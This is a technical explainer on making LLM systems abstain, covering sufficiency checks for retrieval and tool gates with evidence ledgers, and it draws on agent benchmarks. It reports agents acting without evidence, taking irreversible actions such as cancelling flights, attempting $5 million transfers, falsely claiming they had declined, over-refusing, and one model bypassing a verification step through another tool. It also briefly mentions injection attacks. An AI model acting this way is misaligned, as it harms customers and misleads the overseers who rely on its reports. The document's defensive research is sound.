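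3. **Decide whether the evidence is sufficient before showing the model the form.** For C2, the program can run the lookup first and skip the form if it finds nothing. If the evidence is a passage of prose, a separate call can first ask whether the passage answers the question. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, found that answering freely and then converting the answer to a form in a second call recovered most of the accuracy that open-weight models lost when they did both at once. Their questions all had answers, so this is only indirect support. The first call needs testing too, because Sonnet 4.6 fabricated in 98% of its prose answers.

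If a single call has to both judge whether the evidence is sufficient and give an answer, the model should fill in the sufficiency field first. The order of the fields depends on the vendor's rules as well as the schema. Anthropic puts required fields before optional ones, and Google Cloud sometimes sorts fields alphabetically.

4. **Measure how often the model uses the escape.** The operator should run the form on real inputs with the evidence removed, then on the same inputs with the evidence restored. The first run measures fabrication and the second measures over-refusal. Forty trials are too few for a refund system. GPT-5.5's perfect score with escape values is consistent with a true fabrication rate as high as 9%.

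5. **Handle the escape in the receiving program.** The program should treat "insufficient_evidence" as a completed result and pass the case to staff, without retrying or substituting a default. A report on customer sentiment should count such cases separately, since recording them as "neutral" would bring back the invented data. The comparison should also ignore capitalisation, because Anthropic warns that the model may return a listed value with different capital letters, and a program looking for an exact match could miss the escape.

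## Retrieval pipelines that stop when nothing supports an answer

The shop can look up charge C2 by its identifier, and the lookup either finds a record or doesn't. But many questions can't be answered by looking up an identifier. The answer to "Can I return a jacket I wore once?" depends on a passage in the refund policy, so the assistant has to search the text and judge whether what it finds answers the question. In the usual design for retrieval-augmented generation, the program passes the search results to the model, which writes an answer from them even if they are poor.

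Suppose the shop puts its payment records and policies into one searchable collection, and a customer asks whether charge C2 qualifies for a refund. The search returns the refund policy and the record for charge C1. The program pastes both into the prompt under the heading "Context", and the model writes that C2 qualifies.

### The search never comes back empty

Many systems search by meaning. A small model turns the question and every passage into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts on similar subjects. The search then returns the k passages whose lists are closest to the question's, where the developer sets k in advance. If k is five, the search returns five passages even when the collection has nothing on the subject. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) contrasts this with a web cache, which reports a miss when it doesn't hold a page.

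A relevance floor reverses this default. The program discards passages that score below a minimum similarity and abstains if none are left. This takes almost no extra computation because the search has already scored the passages. It works well for questions that are entirely off topic.

Word overlap is a poor test of whether a passage answers a question when both are about the same topic. Chen and colleagues measured relevance as the share of the question's words that appear in the passage. They compared questions that a passage answered with questions that it didn't, and counted how often the answerable one scored higher. It did so in 99.3% of pairs when the unanswerable questions were about something else, but in only 57.3% when people had written them about the same passage. Guessing would get 50%.

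The record of C1 is a near miss because it has the same format as a record of C2 would, and perhaps the same amount. A floor low enough to admit genuine payment records will therefore admit this one too. Raising the floor would start to exclude useful passages that use different words from the customer's.

### Relevant text that doesn't answer the question

Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, illustrate the problem by asking which laboratory contained the room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining that a 404 error means the server can't find a page is highly relevant, but it doesn't name a laboratory. A passage that places room 404 at CERN answers the question.

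*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient for a question if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in that context. The text has to contain the connections needed to reach the answer, so "Bob's mother was born in New York" is not sufficient to say where Bob was born. Text that allows several answers is insufficient unless it also shows which one applies. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas.

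A system can apply this definition before answering because doing so doesn't require knowing the right answer. However, A′ doesn't have to be true, so a passage containing a wrong answer still counts as sufficient.

To apply the definition automatically, Joren and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a question, the retrieved text and one worked example. The model broke the question into smaller ones, answered them and then labelled the text sufficient or insufficient. On 115 difficult cases that people had labelled, it was right 93% of the time. It wrongly labelled four sufficient texts as insufficient and four insufficient texts as sufficient. Those last four were about one in thirteen of the insufficient texts, but with so few cases, the true rate could be more than double that.

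### What models do when the text falls short

The models that Joren and colleagues tested are now history, but their results show the basic pattern. This is how five of them responded to the labelled questions with insufficient text, rounded to whole percentages and starting with the model that was wrong most often:

| Model | Wrong | Abstained | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40% | 50% | 10% |
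| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37% | 54% | 10% |
| Gemma 27B | 35% | 56% | 10% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19% | 73% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 62% | 23% |

Giving a model insufficient documents may be worse than giving it none. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly with no documents and 66.1% with insufficient ones. The comparison exaggerates the effect, though, because the first figure covers every question and the second covers only those with insufficient documents, which are probably harder.

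On standard benchmarks, the larger models answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the automatic rater judged the text insufficient. Some of these were yes-or-no questions, which a guess gets right half the time. In others, the text supplied one of the facts needed and the model remembered the rest. Joren and colleagues therefore thought that abstaining whenever the text was insufficient would be too strict. They combined the rater's label and the model's own estimate of its confidence in a logistic regression, a formula that weights the two signals and adds them, and had the system answer only when the result was above a cut-off. This raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2% to 10%. For Gemma on one set of difficult questions, the regression gave the sufficiency label no weight.

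Adding the signals can let high confidence make up for missing evidence, which was also the weakness of Hintsanen's support deficit. That may suit a trivia assistant, where a correct answer from memory is welcome. For refunds, the system has to require sufficient text.

Newer studies find the same problem. Chen and colleagues told 12 open-weight models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40% and 99.3% of these questions. They also refused up to 29.7% of the questions whose answers were in the documents.

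In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested more than 30 models on a wider range of defects. They started with questions that leading models could answer, then used language models to damage the question or its documents in 176 ways. These fell into six categories, including missing information, contradictions, ambiguity and false premises. One set had 1,600 questions with a single passage each, and another had 1,506 questions with several documents each. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best model on single passages, where it refused correctly 73.0% of the time, but its rate on several documents was 36.1%. The best model on several documents, DeepSeek-R1, reached 47.4%.

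Those scores make the models look more reckless than they were, because a refusal counted only if the model also named the right defect. The share of questions that models answered anyway, averaged across models, is more useful to a system builder:

| Defect | Single passage | Several documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing information | 11.5% | 56.9% |
| Contradiction | 12.3% | 44.2% |

Going from one passage to several made both problems much worse. Faulty test questions may explain some of the difference, since a human reviewer accepted 88.3% of a sample from the multi-document set and 93.1% of one from the single-passage set. Over-refusal was also common. Muhamed and colleagues included mildly damaged questions that a careful reader could still answer. The models refused about a third of these with one passage and nearly half with several documents. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room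 to reason improved its refusals by less than one percentage point.

### Checking for sufficiency before the model writes

A sufficiency check sits between the search and the model that writes the answer. If a large model does the checking, each question costs an extra call. Chen and colleagues built a cheaper checker, RINSE, which takes 36.5 milliseconds per question on one graphics processor. It adds three scores, each aimed at a different way in which text falls short:

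- whether the passages cover every part of the question;
- whether any passage contains something that looks like an answer;
- whether a small language model, reading the passages together, treats them as sufficient.

Given a sufficient and an insufficient set of passages, RINSE scored the sufficient set higher 83.7% of the time. GPT-6 Luna, prompted to label each set as sufficient or insufficient, reached 78.4%. The test disadvantages yes-or-no judges because they get only half credit when they give both sets the same label, as GPT-6 Luna often did.

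Ranking two sets is easier than deciding whether to answer. When Chen and colleagues used RINSE as a gate in front of the 12 models, the share of insufficient questions that got an answer fell from 63.6% to 51.1%, but the share of sufficient questions that got one also fell, from 86.1% to 78.3%. In the shop's example of 800 questions with evidence and 200 without, changes of that size would stop 25 unsupported answers and cause 62 needless refusals. With the shop's figures, this would gain about 100 points for refunds (L = 9) but lose about 85 for opening hours (L = 1). A stricter cut-off would stop more unsupported answers but also cause more needless refusals.

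Google released a check of this kind, the "Sufficient Context Agent", as a public preview in June 2026. Rashtchian and Juan (2026) describe it in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG*. The agent compares the question with the retrieved passages and a rough draft of the answer, lists what is missing and sends the system back to search for it. In their example, a doctor asks about a patient's discharge medicines, diet and allergic reactions. The first search finds nothing on allergies, so the agent requests another for "rashes" or "adverse events".

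This check blocks the final answer while the search continues, which is stronger than attaching a warning to the answer. But the announcement doesn't specify what the system does if the search never succeeds, so it's unclear whether it refuses by default. This matters to the doctor, because notes that don't mention an allergic reaction don't establish that the patient never had one. Google reports 90.1% accuracy on 824 questions with known answers, but this test doesn't measure how the system behaves when no answer exists. An earlier Google product from the same research, a re-ranker in its Vertex AI RAG Engine, only sorts passages by relevance and doesn't block or flag answers.

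### Tying each claim to a passage

Models can answer incorrectly even when the retrieved text is sufficient. The five models in Joren and colleagues' labelled test gave wrong answers 3% to 25% of the time in these cases, so the draft answer needs its own checks.

The program can require every claim to come with a passage's identifier and an exact quotation from it. A simple text search can then catch invented quotations by checking that the passage contains each one. The main overhead is the extra text the model has to write. But a genuine quotation can still fail to support the claim. For example, the model could accurately quote "Charge C1, $49.99" in support of a claim about C2.

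Matching words is also a poor way to judge meaning, as Joren and colleagues found when they scored answers. Asked for Amazon Prime Video's most watched premiere, a model wrote that "the series explores the forging of the Rings of Power". A word match marked this correct because it contains the title of the right series, although it doesn't answer the question. The same method rejected "August 13, 1896" because the reference answer was "13 August 1896".

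An entailment check tests whether anyone who accepts a passage must also accept a given claim. It evaluates one particular answer, whereas a sufficiency check tests whether the text answers the question at all. The record of C1 doesn't entail that C2 qualifies for a refund, so a good checker would reject that claim even though the quotation is accurate.

Entailment checkers can be too strict. Joren and colleagues tested one on their 115 questions, giving it the reference answers. Of the texts it marked as supporting the answer, 94% were sufficient, but it missed 27% of the sufficient texts. Some of those misses probably occurred because the text and the reference answer disagreed. The checker also has to run on every claim, so a long answer needs many calls.

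How the program combines the checker's results matters as much as the checker itself. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) describes RAGAS, a tool for evaluating these systems, as scoring the share of a response's statements that the context supports. An answer with nine supported statements and one invented statement would score 90%, even if the invented statement is "Charge C2 qualifies". A gate should require every claim to pass. If the documents cover only some parts of a question, the system can send the supported claims and state which parts it couldn't answer.

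Methods that examine the finished answer can also misclassify confident answers as supported. Chen and colleagues tested four such methods, all using a small model, on news stories invented so that no model could know them from training. All four performed close to chance, between 50.3% and 52.0%, because the model stayed confident in answers that its passages didn't support.

### Changing the names to see whether the answer follows

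*Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's answer comes from the documents or from memory. The program replaces every name in the question and documents with an invented name of the same type, such as person or place, and changes nothing else. The model answers again, and the program translates the invented names in the new answer back to the originals. If the model used the documents, the translated answer should match its first one. The program does this with three sets of invented names and releases the answer only if at least two of the three match.

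One question asks which position the footballer Gareth Bale played in his final season. The passage says he spent much of his career as a winger but doesn't mention that season. The model first answered "winger". With the name changed, two out of three times it replied that there was no information, so the system abstained.

Nguyen and colleagues compared the method with several others, including Joren and colleagues' sufficiency check. These are the abstention rates with GPT-5.1 on a set in which every question was unanswerable and on an answerable set:

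| Method | Unanswerable | Answerable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No special instruction | 5.1% | 0.6% |
| Prompt that encourages abstention | 38.7% | 5.8% |
| Sufficiency check | 70.7% | 49.6% |
| Twin Worlds | 70.1% | 0.5% |

Twin Worlds abstained on unanswerable questions about as often as the sufficiency check did, and it rarely abstained on answerable ones. On another 200 unanswerable questions, Twin Worlds abstained 71% of the time and the sufficiency check 11%. Nguyen and colleagues chose these 200 partly because the sufficiency check had rated the accompanying documents highly, so the gap is weaker evidence for Twin Worlds than it appears.

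The method requires three extra answers per question and depends on names in those answers. A model that has learned to answer "yes" to refund questions could give the same reply in all three versions and get a perfect score without any record of C2, because "yes" contains no name to translate. The method also can't show whether a document is true, so an answer that follows an outdated policy would pass.

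### When another search helps

An insufficient result may only mean that the first query was poor. In *Bridging Static and Agentic RAG for Taiwanese Historical Question Answering* (2026), a system that could search repeatedly found the key document only in a later round on 18 of 120 questions, and its answers to those questions improved. But repeated searching also sometimes led it to plausible but wrong documents, and it did not consistently outperform a single search. In *NoteVQA* (2026), searching corrected 33 of a model's answers to 252 questions about images but made 28 correct answers wrong.

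Further searches soon bring diminishing returns. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) cites an experiment by McCleary and Ghawaly in which accuracy rose up to about three searches and then levelled off. It also reports that small models in the fact-checking system FIRE repeated nearly identical queries, and that forcing extra searches added cost without improving accuracy.

Searching can also make models less likely to abstain. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?" Allowing up to ten searches raised average accuracy on the answerable half from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable half, average abstention fell from 53.6% to 47.7%, calculated from the models' individual scores (the paper's summary gives the first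 figure as 54.7%). One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for more than half of that fall. The other eight dropped by only 2.5 percentage points on average, so the effect is smaller and less general than the headline result suggests.

The effect of search depth is clearer for one model, o4-mini. As Xie and colleagues raised its limit from 0 to 19 searches, its accuracy on answerable questions peaked at around seven, while abstention on the unanswerable ones kept getting worse. They also measured the cost of each correct response:

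tokens per correctness = total cost / number of correct responses,

where the cost of a question is the number of tokens the model writes, plus a quarter of the tokens it reads, plus 500 for each search. Correct abstentions count as correct responses. Search doubled the average cost, from 382 to 765, and for most models the most expensive questions were the unanswerable ones that they tried to answer.

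One reason may be that documents rarely state that something is unknown. Xie and colleagues sorted the unanswerable questions by what the search had found. Models abstained on 89% to 99% of the questions for which every retrieved document indicated that there was no answer, but on 36% to 57% of those for which misleading documents were at least as common as documents indicating no answer. Adding ten artificial documents indicating no answer per question to the collection raised abstention by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the search ranked them too low. The shop has an easier option, because its program can put the result of the failed lookup into the prompt: "Search of payment records for C2: no match."

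Repetition can also make a wrong answer look reliable. In an example from Julka (2026), *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, a model had to name the pharaoh honoured by the temple in front of the Osireion, an Egyptian monument. The answer is Seti I, but the search returned material about Ramesses II, whose temple is nearby. The model gave the wrong name all five times because it worked from the same wrong material each time. In Julka's tests of ordinary similarity search, 59% of wrong answers were identical in all five attempts. Some of these may have other causes, such as a flawed test question, but a check that relies on agreement between attempts would miss them all.

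The decision about when to stop searching shouldn't be left to the model. The agents in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) kept searching after they had judged their own results useless. They followed a stopping rule in the prompt only partly, if at all, but a step enforced by the program made them stop in line with the evidence. The best stopping point is still unknown. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026), which tried to reduce needless searches, concludes that "safe stopping is not established." A cautious design would allow about three searches, reject any query that nearly repeats an earlier one, and abstain if the searches run out.

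### Contradictory and outdated documents

More searching may not help when the documents disagree, though it is the natural remedy for missing evidence. If one page of the shop's website allows returns for 30 days and another for 60, a third page that says 60 may only be a copy of the second. Joren and colleagues count contradictory text as insufficient, so their check should stop the answer. But in *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), many models missed the conflict and relied on one source without comparing it with the rest, while Claude Sonnet 4 detected every contradiction. The program should show the checker all the passages together, and staff should then correct whichever page is wrong.

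A single misleading document is even harder to handle. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) took passages that answered a question, replaced the correct answer with a plausible wrong one, and counted abstention as the only right response. Telling small models to abstain didn't solve the problem. The test is demanding because, if nothing else in the text contradicts the altered fact, a model can catch it only by trusting its memory over the documents it is supposed to rely on. An attacker could plant such a document, so protection has to come from controlling who can add or change documents.

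A document that was once correct can support a wrong answer after it goes out of date. Rashtchian and Juan's 2025 article mentions the question of how many food allergens American law requires on labels. The answer has been nine since sesame joined the list in 2023. A page from 2022 would count as sufficient because it answers the question clearly, but it would entail the wrong number.

Average accuracy can hide this problem. When Xie and colleagues replaced a 2025 copy of Wikipedia with one from 2018, average accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 71.4% to 71.1%, probably because few of the questions depended on recent events. A shop that changed its refund policy last month would see far more errors on refund questions if its system still retrieved the old policy.

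The shop should therefore store the dates between which each policy applies and filter by date before searching. A customer who bought something in May might be entitled to the terms that applied then, so the newest version isn't always the right one. For facts that change from hour to hour, such as the status of a charge, the program should query the live record and keep copies out of the searchable collection.

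### Stopping when any check fails

Each check misses different problems. The table compares the checks on a question about charge C2, or on a question about the refund policy when the problem is the policy itself. "Should stop" means the result depends on a model's judgement.

| Check | Only C1's record found | Policy out of date | Two policies disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance floor | Passes | Passes | Passes |
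| Sufficiency check | Should stop | Passes | Should stop |
| Exact quotation | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Entailment check | Should stop | Passes | Passes if it reads one policy at a time |
| Matching identifier | Stops | Passes | Passes |
| Dates of validity | Passes | Stops | Stops only an expired policy |

No single check covers all three problems, so the program should send an answer only if every check that applies has passed. It should set its result to a refusal at the start and replace that with the answer only after the last check passes. If a checker crashes or times out, the customer gets the refusal.

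Strict checks also reject good answers. If four independent checks each wrongly reject 5% of good answers, together they reject 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The loss can be much larger, as in Julka's results. Accepting every answer gave 69.7% accuracy. Accepting only answers that three sets of checks (on the answer, the evidence and the search itself) all rated low-risk raised accuracy to 91.9%, but the system then accepted only 7.7% of its answers. Out of 1,000 answers, it would avoid about 297 wrong ones and give up about 626 right ones. If abstaining carries no penalty, that is worthwhile only when a wrong answer loses more than about 2.1 times what a right one gains. If each abstention loses half of what a right answer gains, the figure rises to about 3.7.

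Each of Julka's checks compares a score with a cut-off and so rejects some good answers, while an exact match on a charge's identifier rejects almost none. The shop can therefore answer many more questions if it sends every question that contains an identifier to the lookup and uses the prose pipeline only for questions that need it, such as the one about the jacket.

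## Tool gates: no action until the evidence is on record

A program can hold back an answer about a jacket until every check has passed. But an agent handling a refund makes a series of tool calls, and each takes effect as soon as the program runs it. The agent starts with little more than the customer's message and gathers evidence as it works, so a refund with no support at the third step may have full support by the sixth. The agent's actions also change the facts. For example, once it refunds charge C2, that charge is no longer eligible for a refund.

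Because some actions are hard to reverse, the system has to check the evidence before each consequential action. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes an AI travel agent asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Leading models cancelled the flight, found no suitable replacement and told the user that the rebooking had failed, which left the user with no flight.

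### Permission and support

An action requires both permission and support, which are separate conditions. An assistant has permission if it is allowed to issue refunds. To have support for refunding C2, it must also have established the facts that this particular refund requires. An assistant that is allowed to issue refunds may have no support for this one. It could also have proof that C2 is a duplicate but lack permission to refund it, if only staff may refund charges of that size.

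An administrator can set permissions once, but the program has to check for every call whether the evidence supports it, because the answer depends on the call's arguments. Taking the refund tool away from the assistant would stop correct refunds as well as mistaken ones. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) built test cases across ten families of policy in which every violation uses a tool the agent is allowed to use, so a list of permitted tools would catch none of them.

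### The evidence ledger

Lin and colleagues apply their rule about supported actions in a benchmark called SafeActBench. It uses an evidence ledger, which records each established fact, the tool call that produced it and the entity and state that the fact describes, since it counts for no other. For the duplicate charge, the ledger might look like this:

| Step | Tool call | Result | What it establishes for the refund of C2 |
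| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Look up charge C1 | $49.99 | Nothing |
| 2 | Look up charge C2 | $49.99 | The amount |
| 3 | List the charges for the order | One purchase, charged as both C1 and C2 | C2 is a duplicate |
| 4 | Check C2's refund status | Eligible | C2 is eligible now |
| 5 | Refund C2, $49.99 | Refund number R42 | |
| 6 | Notify the customer, quoting R42 | Sent | |

The amount in step 1 matches, but it doesn't count because it belongs to C1. Likewise, the notice in step 6 must give R42, the number this refund returned. If the refund tool only confirms that it received the request, the agent may also have to check the charge's new status before telling the customer that the refund has gone through.

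Lin and colleagues use the ledger to score agents after a run, with a program rather than a language model as judge, but a company could use the same kind of record to block unsupported tool calls. The program seems accurate enough for that. Reviewers checked 300 of its verdicts and overturned 3 of the 150 "supported" verdicts and 2 of the 150 "unsupported" ones. It also rejected all 50 test cases with evidence about the wrong entity or an outdated state. An early version mishandled dates and rejected four valid runs, a bug that would have blocked legitimate actions in a live gate.

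Writing the requirements is less exact. Before discussing their differences, two annotators agreed on 93% of judgements about whether a requirement was necessary and 87% of judgements about whether the evidence had established it.

### Agents that act too early

SafeActBench has 656 cases from six fields, including customer service, finance and healthcare. In 86 of them, the agent only decides whether to allow, block or defer a fixed action. In the other 570, it has to find the evidence with tools and then act or refrain. Lin and colleagues tested five models, each in two harnesses, which are the programs that give a model its tools and return the results. The table shows each model in the harness associated with its own family.

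| Model and harness | Judged a fixed action correctly | Completed a single-action task | Acted before the evidence was complete | Succeeded when it acted on complete evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.7% | 60.3% | 38.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 96.5% | 52.7% | 45.8% | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek Harness | 96.5% | 61.1% | 38.9% | 100.0% |
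| Qwen3.8-Flash, Qwen Code | 91.9% | 58.8% | 37.3% | 97.5% |
| GLM-5.2, ZCode | 97.7% | 32.1% | 66.9% | 97.7% |

The percentages for early action cover only runs in which the agent acted. Claude Opus 5 acted too early in 38.8% of those runs, but when it waited for complete evidence, it succeeded every time. An early action can still be correct, so these figures don't measure how many refunds would have gone wrong. They suggest a gate could help a great deal if agents responded to a blocked call by finishing the investigation.

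The fixed-action and single-action cases were different tasks, which could explain part of the gap. Lin and colleagues therefore gave three of the combinations the same 100 tasks in both forms. The agents judged 95% to 99% of the tasks correctly when given all the evidence and a proposed action, but completed 28% to 52% when they had to find the evidence and construct the action themselves.

In another test, the researchers proposed the action and left the agents to find the evidence. The gap shrank to about 5 percentage points for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in their own harnesses. Scoring was looser because only the final decision counted, but agents may also do better when they have a specific action to check. A gate gives them one when it rejects a particular call and lists the missing facts.

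Lin and colleagues also tested what agents do when the evidence can't be found. They took 43 single-action tasks and made one decisive record unavailable, then tried several additions. The table shows how many of the 43 tasks still ended in an action:

| Condition | DeepSeek | GLM | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Record missing | 23 | 20 | 23 |
| Plus a warning that missing evidence doesn't imply safety | 21 | 20 | 21 |
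| Plus the relevant tool results, gathered for the agent | 18 | 14 | 13 |
| Plus a claim by the requester that the record had been checked and was fine | 6 | 10 | 6 |

When the record was missing and nothing was added, the agents acted in 66 runs, and in 65 of these they had queried the tool that should have supplied the record. The warning made no clear difference, so such a warning in the system prompt is a poor substitute for a gate. The requester's claim had the largest effect. Surprisingly, it made the agents more cautious, perhaps because it drew attention to the missing record or looked suspicious. Even then, they acted without the record in 14% to 23% of the tasks.

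### Agents that stop too soon

SafeActBench tests for investigated non-action with 175 tasks in which the right outcome is no action. The agent passes only if it first completes the investigation that shows why. These tasks need an average of 5.6 specified lookups, and agents gave up before finishing in 22% to 63% of runs, depending on the combination. They changed nothing they shouldn't have, but an agent that stops investigating early would also turn away a customer who was owed a refund.

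A gate that runs only before tool calls can't catch this, because an agent that gives up makes no call. *FIRE* (2026) describes rules that also run when the agent tries to stop. With such a rule, the shop could reject "I can't refund C2" until its ledger contains a search for C2. It would need to limit how many times it sends the agent back, or a failed database could trap the agent in a loop.

Another approach is to track the whole procedure. *PolicyGuide* (2026) turns a policy into a graph of steps, follows each open request through the graph and directs the agent to the next step. This raised the share of tasks that agents completed on all four attempts by an average of 20 percentage points.

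### Agents that notice too late

Liu and colleagues' benchmark, released in July 2026, measures needless refusals and wrongful actions together. It contains 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in a pair are identical except for one change that makes acting wrong, such as a missing detail, a failed tool or two conflicting records. A model gets credit for a pair only if it acts on the sound task and declines the altered one. A model that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that chooses at random can't score above 25%.

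Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models at 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, but they made quite different errors. Gemini handled 90.5% of the sound tasks correctly and 65.4% of the altered ones, while Opus handled 76.5% and 79.0%. A shop that loses far more from a wrong refund than from a needless refusal would prefer Opus. Both models now have successors, so the kinds of failure matter more than the scores.

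Models were no more careful when a task asked them to change something. On average, they correctly declined 58.5% of the altered tasks that asked for a change and 61.8% of those that asked only for information.

Models often went ahead even after a tool result had revealed the problem. These cases made up 74% of the failures to abstain in tasks where the problem emerged only during the work. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of runs on altered tasks, the model went ahead and then falsely reported that it had declined. Three models tried to transfer $5 million, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

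A balance check or a rule about transfers can stop that last mistake. The flight mistake is harder to stop, because an airline's policy may well allow a customer to cancel without booking a replacement. The need for a replacement comes from this customer's request, so a gate based only on the policy would allow the cancellation. The airline could instead give the agent a single rebooking tool that secures the new seat before releasing the old one and changes nothing if it can't secure the new seat.

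### The right result by luck

Tests that measure only the outcome miss unsupported actions that happen to turn out well. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks to cancel a reservation and says it was made that morning. The airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. If the agent cancels without checking the booking time and the customer is telling the truth, the final database is still correct.

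Rabinovich and colleagues ran six models on 50 simulated airline tasks, four times each, and looked for cases like this. In 8% to 17% of the runs that changed a record, depending on the model, the agent reached the right result without making a required check. The rate was highest for GPT-5-chat, at 17 of 98 runs. The check agents most often skipped was confirming that a new flight was available before moving a passenger onto it.

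In another example, a patient asks a clinic for an appointment and mentions being a Gold member, which brings a discount. Almost every agent calculated the price without looking up the membership. This fault would go unnoticed as long as patients told the truth, but any patient could exploit it by lying about their membership.

### What enforcement changes

These benchmarks measure agents that choose whether to check. Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, tested the effect of making the check compulsory. Their system, ToolGuard, has a language model match each passage of a written policy to the tools it governs and then write guard code for those tools. The code runs before each tool call, blocks any call that would break the policy, and returns an explanation to the agent. For a cancellation, the guard fetches the reservation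 itself and compares the booking time with the current time, so the check happens even if the agent forgets it.

The test covered 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids, with ten attempts at each. Without guards, 45% of attempts succeeded, and the agent got 5 of the 22 tasks right all ten times. With guards, 68.5% of attempts succeeded, and the agent got 11 tasks right all ten times. When the agent was instead shown the policy again before each action and asked to reconsider, it got only 6 tasks right all ten times. These reminders produced 786 alerts, but the agent was free to ignore them.

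Every request in this test broke the policy, so the result doesn't show how often the guards would block a legitimate one. The paper's other tests give some reason for concern. Without human correction, the generated guards passed an average of 75% of the hand-written tests for each tool. Faulty code sometimes kept a guard from finishing, which mostly caused failures on requests it should have approved.

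*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) also turns a written policy into a gate, but restricts the model to filling in simple rules from a fixed list of conditions. The gate decides in microseconds without calling a model. The table shows how many calls changed something and how many of those broke the policy.

| Test and agent model | Violations without the gate | Violations with the gate | Compliant calls, without and with |
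| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline, Gemma 4 26B | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) | 119 and 113 |
| Retail, Gemma 4 26B | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) | 423 and 542 |
| Airline, Llama 3.3 70B | 359 of 413 (86.9%) | 2 of 28 (7.1%) | 54 and 26 |

On the airline tasks, Gemma's violations fell to nearly zero with the gate, while its number of compliant calls hardly changed. In the retail test, compliant calls rose by 119, which suggests that blocked agents often completed the missing step and tried again. With the gate, Llama completed more tasks overall but made only half as many compliant calls, so the gate may have discouraged some legitimate actions.

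The 66.3% figure depends on a strict reading of the rule that customers must confirm changes. Under a more lenient reading, it falls to 36.8%, and the gate still cuts violations about 14-fold. This is the best direct evidence for enforcement so far, though it comes from simulated customers and fairly small models.

Some policies depend on what people said, which guard code may not be able to check. Zwerdling and colleagues describe guards that can read the conversation, but *PolicyGuard* (2026) reports that the code ToolGuard generates can't access it. Instead, PolicyGuard has a language model read the whole dialogue before each change. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt that design, it lengthened the average simulation by 74%. The design also makes the gate depend on a model's judgement again, so it seems best to use it only for conditions that code can't test.

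### Rules that block the wrong calls

A gate enforces a bad rule as strictly as a good one. Yu and colleagues found that a model had turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated. The blocked tools included the two needed to look users up for authentication, so no user could have been authenticated and every tool would have stayed blocked. Another rule would have required the user's approval even to check a flight's status.

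Simple checks against the list of tools found faults of this kind in 29 of the 79 candidate rules for the airline and 7 of the 53 for the retailer. These checks cover one rule at a time, so two rules that each prevent the other from being satisfied can still pass.

A rule can also run without errors but enforce the wrong condition. A telecoms policy required agents to make sure a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the model wrote a rule that blocked payment requests whenever a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught this by replaying the rules over old transcripts. In successful runs, the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. Any operator with saved conversations can run the same check before turning on a gate.

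Even a sound rule can block a lot of useful work. Yu and colleagues tested their gate against attackers who plant instructions in material that the agent reads. In a banking test, the gate cut the attack success rate from 46.5% to zero, partly by allowing payments only to recipients whom the user had named or paid before. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. One of the blocked tasks was paying a genuine bill whose account number appeared only in the bill. In a workplace-messaging test, correcting a rule that had never taken effect stopped the 15 of 105 attacks that were still succeeding, but it cut the completion of ordinary tasks from 57.1% to 14.3%.

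Checking each call separately also misses violations that build up over several calls. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows that pass every individual check and still break the policy. If the shop's assistant may refund up to $100 per customer per day, three refunds of $49.99 would each pass a check on the amount and together exceed the limit. The gate has to add up the customer's refunds for that day from the ledger before it allows another.

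### Building the gate

The shop can route every tool call through one function, shown here in pseudocode:

```
handle(call):
    if call.tool is on the read-only list:
        result = run(call)
        ledger.add(call, result)
        return result

    if call.tool has no list of requirements:
        return Blocked(call, "no rule covers this action")

    for need in requirements(call):
        if ledger does not establish need:
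            return Blocked(call, need, how_to_establish(need))

    result = run(call)
    ledger.add(call, result)
    return result
```

The first step is to classify each tool as read-only or consequential. Of the 541 tools in Liu and colleagues' benchmark, 176 change something and the rest only look up or validate information, so most tools may need no gate. Any tool not on the read-only list should count as consequential, including tools added later. Every route to the same effect needs the same gate, because agents can use an ungated tool instead. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed a required verification step by using a different tool.

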